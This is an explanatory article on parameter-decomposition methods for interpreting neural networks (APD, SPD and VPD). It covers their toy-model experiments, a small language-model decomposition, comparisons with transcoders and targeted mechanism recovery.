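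APD found components very close to these five. It also did so in a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

| Network | Cosine similarity to the true columns | Length relative to the true columns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are almost perfect, but the components are 7 to 11% too short. The components still sum to W, so the missing length must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the losses conflict. The simplicity loss penalises the size of singular values as well as their number, so shortening a component lowers this loss. The minimality loss is lower when components reproduce the interference between features, which they can do by including small pieces of each other's columns. SAEs shrink their latents in a similar way.

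APD was harder to apply to the smaller network. It was brittle there, and worked only after the team computed the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The next network was trained to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, nearly all of them zero at any one time. It had only 50 neurons, but it handled all 100 functions about equally well, using several neurons for each. This worked better than the obvious solution of giving one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the other 50. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation".

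The team started APD with 130 components because some always "die" (become permanently inactive). APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, using largely the same neurons as the original network did for that function. To test whether the components were separate, the team removed half of them at random. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but a lot when they removed those too.

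But some components had partly taken on a second function, and removing them did damage where it shouldn't have. The setting for k made this hard to avoid. On average, one input was active at a time. With k at 1.28, APD had spare places for active components and spread some functions over several of them. With k at 1, it often had too few places, and more components took on two whole functions.

In a third experiment, the team divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, which spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer mostly fixed both problems.

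Rank is also a flawed measure of simplicity when a component spans layers. A mechanism that uses a rank-one matrix in one layer has a total rank of 1, but one that does essentially the same job with a rank-one matrix in each of three layers has a total rank of 3. APD therefore favours mechanisms in single layers, although one of its claimed advantages was that it would not depend on the architecture. This bias may have affected the results on a fourth network, which the team wired by hand to compute four wavy functions. APD put some of that network's weights in the wrong components, even in a run that Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked.

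The compressed computation model later turned out to be a poor example of compressed computation. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced its better-than-expected performance to an accident of the design. The network carries its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so a little of every input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons improved performance by correcting this leakage. The improvement grew with the amount of leakage and vanished without it.

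The removal tests still count, because they concern what the components do in this particular network. But the answer key was based on the assumption that the network contained 100 separate ReLU mechanisms, which now looks doubtful. A similar network may be a better test model. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page lists a July 2026 follow-up which concludes that such a network probably does compute in superposition if training penalises the fourth power of its errors. This penalises large errors so heavily that ignoring half the functions is no longer a good strategy.

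Filan also worried that these experiments were more about representations than mechanisms. Each had one correct component per input feature, much as an SAE should have one latent per feature. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested adding a rotation in the middle of the superposition network. Every input would need the whole rotation, so APD should find one extra component that is always active and represents no feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried a version with an identity matrix in the middle, APD failed on this version, but its successor succeeded.

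### What would count as a feature

The definitions of "feature" that researchers have considered all have problems. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature must be a property people can interpret, networks can't have features for concepts people don't know yet. If a feature is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, then the features of one network are defined by the neurons of another.

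Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Whether "cat or car" is a feature then depends on the network. Cats and cars mostly appear in different inputs, so a merged component would usually have more rank than an input needed, which would add to the bit count above. APD should therefore find two mechanisms, and so two features. If the network had a mechanism that responded to both in the same way, "cat or car" would be a real feature of that network.

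The definition should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose a layer applies a linear map in d dimensions, and varied text uses all of them. A transcoder can describe the map with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs, with no natural stopping point. APD should find a single component of rank d, because if it kept adding narrower components, they would no longer sum to the original weights.

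For example, suppose the map in two dimensions that leaves every vector unchanged is split into three rank-one components along directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, 120 degrees apart. The components add up to the original map only if each has strength ⅔. But for an input along u₁, the first component then returns only ⅔u₁, and the other two supply the remaining third, so all three are active. Raising each strength to 1 lets the first component return the whole input by itself, but the sum is then one and a half times the original map. A transcoder's components don't have to add up to the original map. The superposition network could have five components in two dimensions only because its matrix starts from five separate inputs.

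This is a good argument, but the APD paper did not test it, because Braun and colleagues left multidimensional mechanisms to future work. The argument also depends on the strict definition of "inactive", which APD could only approximate. In its 2026 account of the later methods, Goodfire still presents the conclusion as an expectation, writing that parameter decomposition "should not exhibit feature splitting" because unneeded components must be removable in any combination.

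Braun and colleagues similarly suggest that the SAE latent for Einstein points partly in the same direction as other physics latents because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction. Sharkey told Filan that this might only "kick the can down the road", since the mechanisms could have a geometry of their own that needs explaining.

APD also might not divide some networks at all. If a network trained on modular addition uses all its mechanisms on every input, APD would return the original network as one component. Sharkey said he was willing to accept that result. He expects language models to be different because they do different things with different inputs.

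### Is there a true decomposition to find?

APD limits the number of components used on each input, not the total. Filan asked what stops it from using components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another when both inputs rely on the same machinery, since each input would still use only three. Sharkey answered, roughly, that both sets have to imitate what the network does, so training would push them towards the same parts until they merged.

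Filan pointed out that this assumes there is a true decomposition for the components to move towards, whereas APD might just find the nicest way of dividing the network up. Sharkey replied, "This is a question I haven't quite made up my mind on yet." He said that even in a toy model, where the designer knows the intended mechanisms, a different account could be just as correct while using more parts or more complicated ones, and that the designer's account might be better only because it is shorter. Later in the interview, he said that researchers have to be "opinionated" about what makes a good explanation.

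If a true decomposition exists, APD could get it wrong. Braun and colleagues say that APD can be right only if parameter linearity holds, meaning that the mechanisms add together in parameter space and the unused ones can be removed. This assumption held approximately in their toy models, and they say it is an empirical question whether it holds in real networks. If a decomposition is only the shortest description, then the three criteria define success. In that case, recovering the designer's mechanisms in a toy model shows that the optimisation works, but not that the criteria are the right ones.

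The two views agree on some tests. Removing components that APD identifies as inactive should not change the network's output on unseen inputs, and Sharkey wants researchers to get the same decomposition when they repeat it on a large enough part of the data. By 2026, Goodfire was calling components that meet all the criteria "strong candidates" for a network's ground truth mechanisms, with "ground truth" in quotation marks.

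## Deciding which parts a network uses: from toy models to a language model

APD used gradients to estimate which components an input needs, and its estimates could be badly wrong. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which weakens parts of the network at random and checks whether the output changes.

SPD also works with much smaller parts, splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns holds about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840, one for each row and column. SPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can still handle superposition. But it splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group.

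### Causal importance

Every subcomponent has a causal importance on each input, a number g from 0 to 1 that measures how much the network needs it. Ablating the subcomponent (switching it off, wholly or partly) should change the output if g is 1 and leave it unchanged if g is 0. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny neural network for each subcomponent to predict it.

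During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a strength

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0.3 gets a random strength between 0.3 and 1, and one with g = 0 can land anywhere between off and fully on. SPD runs the network at these strengths and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty pushes every g towards zero, so g stays high only where ablation does damage. Researchers no longer have to guess k, the number of active components, in advance.

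SPD did better than APD on the same toy models. APD's components for the superposition networks had been 7 to 11% too short, whereas SPD's had the right directions to three decimal places and the right lengths to within about 1%. On the version with an added identity matrix, SPD found the five columns plus two subcomponents that made up the identity matrix. It also worked on a network whose neurons were spread over three layers, while APD had worked poorly with more than two.

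The two methods disagreed about the "compressed computation" network. APD had divided the network's output weights into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents active together, which amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD's k was badly chosen. But they say they had been unsure which answer to expect, so this is weaker evidence for SPD than the superposition result, where they knew the answer beforehand.

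### Why any combination has to be removable

APD could only estimate whether unneeded parts were removable in any combination. Random strengths let SPD try many of the combinations. Suppose part A adds 5 to an output and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed the unneeded parts together could label both unimportant. But removing either part alone changes the output by 5, so both count as important if unneeded parts must be removable in any combination.

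Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version of the loophole in APD's first two criteria. Each training input gets its own component, built so that it alone produces the network's output for that input, and one last component makes up the difference from the original weights. Anyone could build this lookup table from a list of inputs and outputs without looking inside the network, and it wouldn't help predict what the network does with a new input. The stricter rule excludes it because switching on other inputs' components would ruin the output.

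The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If parts 1 and 2 are enough for one input, and parts 2 and 3 are enough for another, then a network built from all three should handle both. Without the rule, even thousands of correct explanations of single inputs might not combine into an explanation of the network.

### An adversary and a frequency penalty

Random ablations can miss the worst combinations. Suppose 100 unneeded parts each shift an output by 1, half of them up and half down. At random strengths the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 3. Keeping every upward shift and removing every downward one moves it by 50.

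Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) looks for such combinations. An optimiser adjusts the strengths of the unneeded parts to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents to withstand it. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this adversary, they could find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD also keeps SPD's random ablations, mainly to stop training from stalling early.

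An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. In a network that uses superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise, much like the 100 shifts above, and an adversary could make them all add up in the same direction. When evaluating a decomposition, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same settings for every input in a batch. It can still exploit systematic faults, but it has little chance to exploit the noise on any one input.

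VPD's other main addition is a penalty for frequent use. Sharkey had noticed that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations. The existing penalty on importance didn't discourage this, because one subcomponent in use at 200 positions in the text costs the same as two in use at 100 positions each. VPD adds a cost of s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent in use at s positions:

one combined subcomponent: 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530

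two separate subcomponents: 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332

Separating the two computations now incurs a smaller penalty. A description-length argument supports this formula. Errors in a frequently used part do more damage, so stating its weights precisely enough takes more bits. But Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

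Finally, VPD gives each matrix a leftover part, equal to the original weights minus all the subcomponents, so that the parts add up exactly to the original matrix. The leftover part always has an importance of zero, so the adversary can remove it.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues published their language-model study in May 2026. They decomposed 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens (words or pieces of words) to vectors and back. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At any one position in the text, the model used about 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

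The quality of the reconstruction depends on which subcomponents are on, with the leftover parts excluded:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

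The 82% figure shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. A short explanation has to use only the subcomponents that are needed, and those recover 8 to 12%, far below the 75% in Greenblatt's bet. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced a single layer. They caution that the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute. They also note that VPD doesn't train on the last two settings in the table. Training on them would make the scores almost perfect without capturing more of the model's computation.

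To test for feature splitting, the team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens (the earlier figure of 9,972 used a different definition of "alive"). In transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep producing narrower parts when more subcomponents are available.

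VPD also made progress on attention, where SDL methods have struggled with computations that span several heads. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, and moves more information from tokens whose keys match the query well. In the model's second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, but other heads attend to it too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weights in several heads and in use on more than 96% of tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference.

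The team also looked at how subcomponents work together on particular prompts. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversary found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895. Their roles seemed to fit a plausible explanation, with some carrying the information that a princess is female and others detecting the verb "lost". But when an adversary chose which of the remaining subcomponents to switch on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 against the adversary. The six were enough to produce the answer, but they left out most of the computation behind it. Other methods that search for small circuits without an adversary may well have the same problem.

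Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would predict surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to a model's weights. LoRAs trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in general text. LoRAs trained on 10 examples still did better near emoticons, but worse in general text. The team cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents only for emoticons. Still, the hand edit needed no training, and even the LoRA examples came from places where the subcomponent was important according to VPD.

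### Limits of the language-model results

VPD at first seemed better than transcoders because it raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had an advantage. The best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

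However, those transcoders did well only when they received clean activations from the original model, as they had in training. When they received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, as they would if they replaced the whole series of layers, the loss rose by roughly 3. With VPD, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to suit one test setup instead of imitating the layers. This is an advantage for VPD, but it doesn't show that VPD offers a better trade-off overall.

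The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. The team measured the divergence between the predictions of the original and ablated models, which is zero if they are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary could score at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts wrecks the model. Some fragility is acceptable because of the noise problem, but the team doesn't know how much. They suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people would realistically want to make. They also suspect that it could be much more robust than it is now.

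Separate runs of VPD don't agree closely either. The team matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from a run with a different random start. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Standard transcoders scored 0.81. Sharkey had wanted repeated decompositions to give the same result, but Bushnaq and colleagues now think a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a stable number of subcomponents doesn't mean that VPD has found a unique set.

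VPD also relies on a large network that nobody has explained. A single transformer predicts all the importance values, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. Ablations can check its predictions, but the compute required could become a problem for larger models.

In an online discussion of the study, one reader objected that VPD seems to depend on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a character who is trying not to get caught, might be active much of the time. A co-author replied that VPD can find such parts, as it did with the previous-token pair. He conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all were active on every token. He said that separating circuits that are active often but not always should be possible in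 theory, but he didn't know whether VPD could do it in practice. The previous-token example therefore doesn't fully answer the objection, because finding one mechanism that is always active is easier than separating several.

### Tests on other models

The most independent test came before VPD, when Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They weren't part of Sharkey's team, but they contributed to SPD's code and thank its authors for "frequent debate". They changed the importance function so it could account for a word's context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" matters more for predicting what follows.

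Their first model had two attention layers. Its task was simply to find an earlier copy of the last token and predict whatever came after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. It used one subcomponent in each query, key and value matrix except the last value matrix, where it used 11, probably because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The output matched the original model's well, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably.

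Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. The result is promising, but two sentences leave most of the model's weights unconstrained.

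*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) addresses that problem. Sharkey is a co-author and Antoine Vigouroux is at MATS, so the paper extends the method more than it independently tests it. The researcher chooses some target text, and VPD breaks down only the parts of the network that process it. All other mechanisms go into the leftover part of each matrix. This part stays on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on target text, so the subcomponents must be able to process that text without it.

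They first extracted the same four-layer model's mechanisms for CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the full decomposition's compute and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but diverged by at least 2 on every other language they tried.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. In Python code, "import numpy as" is usually followed by "np", and "import pandas as" by "pd". They found subcomponents specific to each phrase, and ablating them removed the completions with almost no effect on other text. When they decomposed the model on the two phrases alone, as Christensen and Smith had done with their two sentences, every ablation had large side effects.

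They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed each phrase with the other's abbreviation. The swap is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit that the parts do what researchers think they do, because it tests a specific prediction that training didn't optimise for. It was still an easy case, since the phrases are short and memorised. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that the method could lose some of a model's mechanisms for a task if it has several redundant ones.

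### What kind of description should be short?

Even a perfect VPD result would be incomplete, because VPD looks for a short description of the parameters a model uses on an input, while Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation itself. A few simple subcomponents can still interact in complicated ways through a nonlinearity. The team's diagrams of the princess prompt show how strongly each subcomponent influenced the next, but nobody could use them to calculate the output without the original model. The rank limit and the frequency penalty are proxies, and the team has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

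This is why Sharkey's stream is now turning to manifolds. On MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, he suggests that "computational manifolds", which he describes as projections of activation manifolds, may give a shorter description than SDL latents or VPD subcomponents. For example, suppose a network uses a circle of weekdays to work out which day falls a given number of days later. A list of parts might need separate entries for many combinations of day and interval, while a description based on the circle needs only the rule that each day is a seventh of a turn. Sharkey says only that manifolds are "likely part of the answer".
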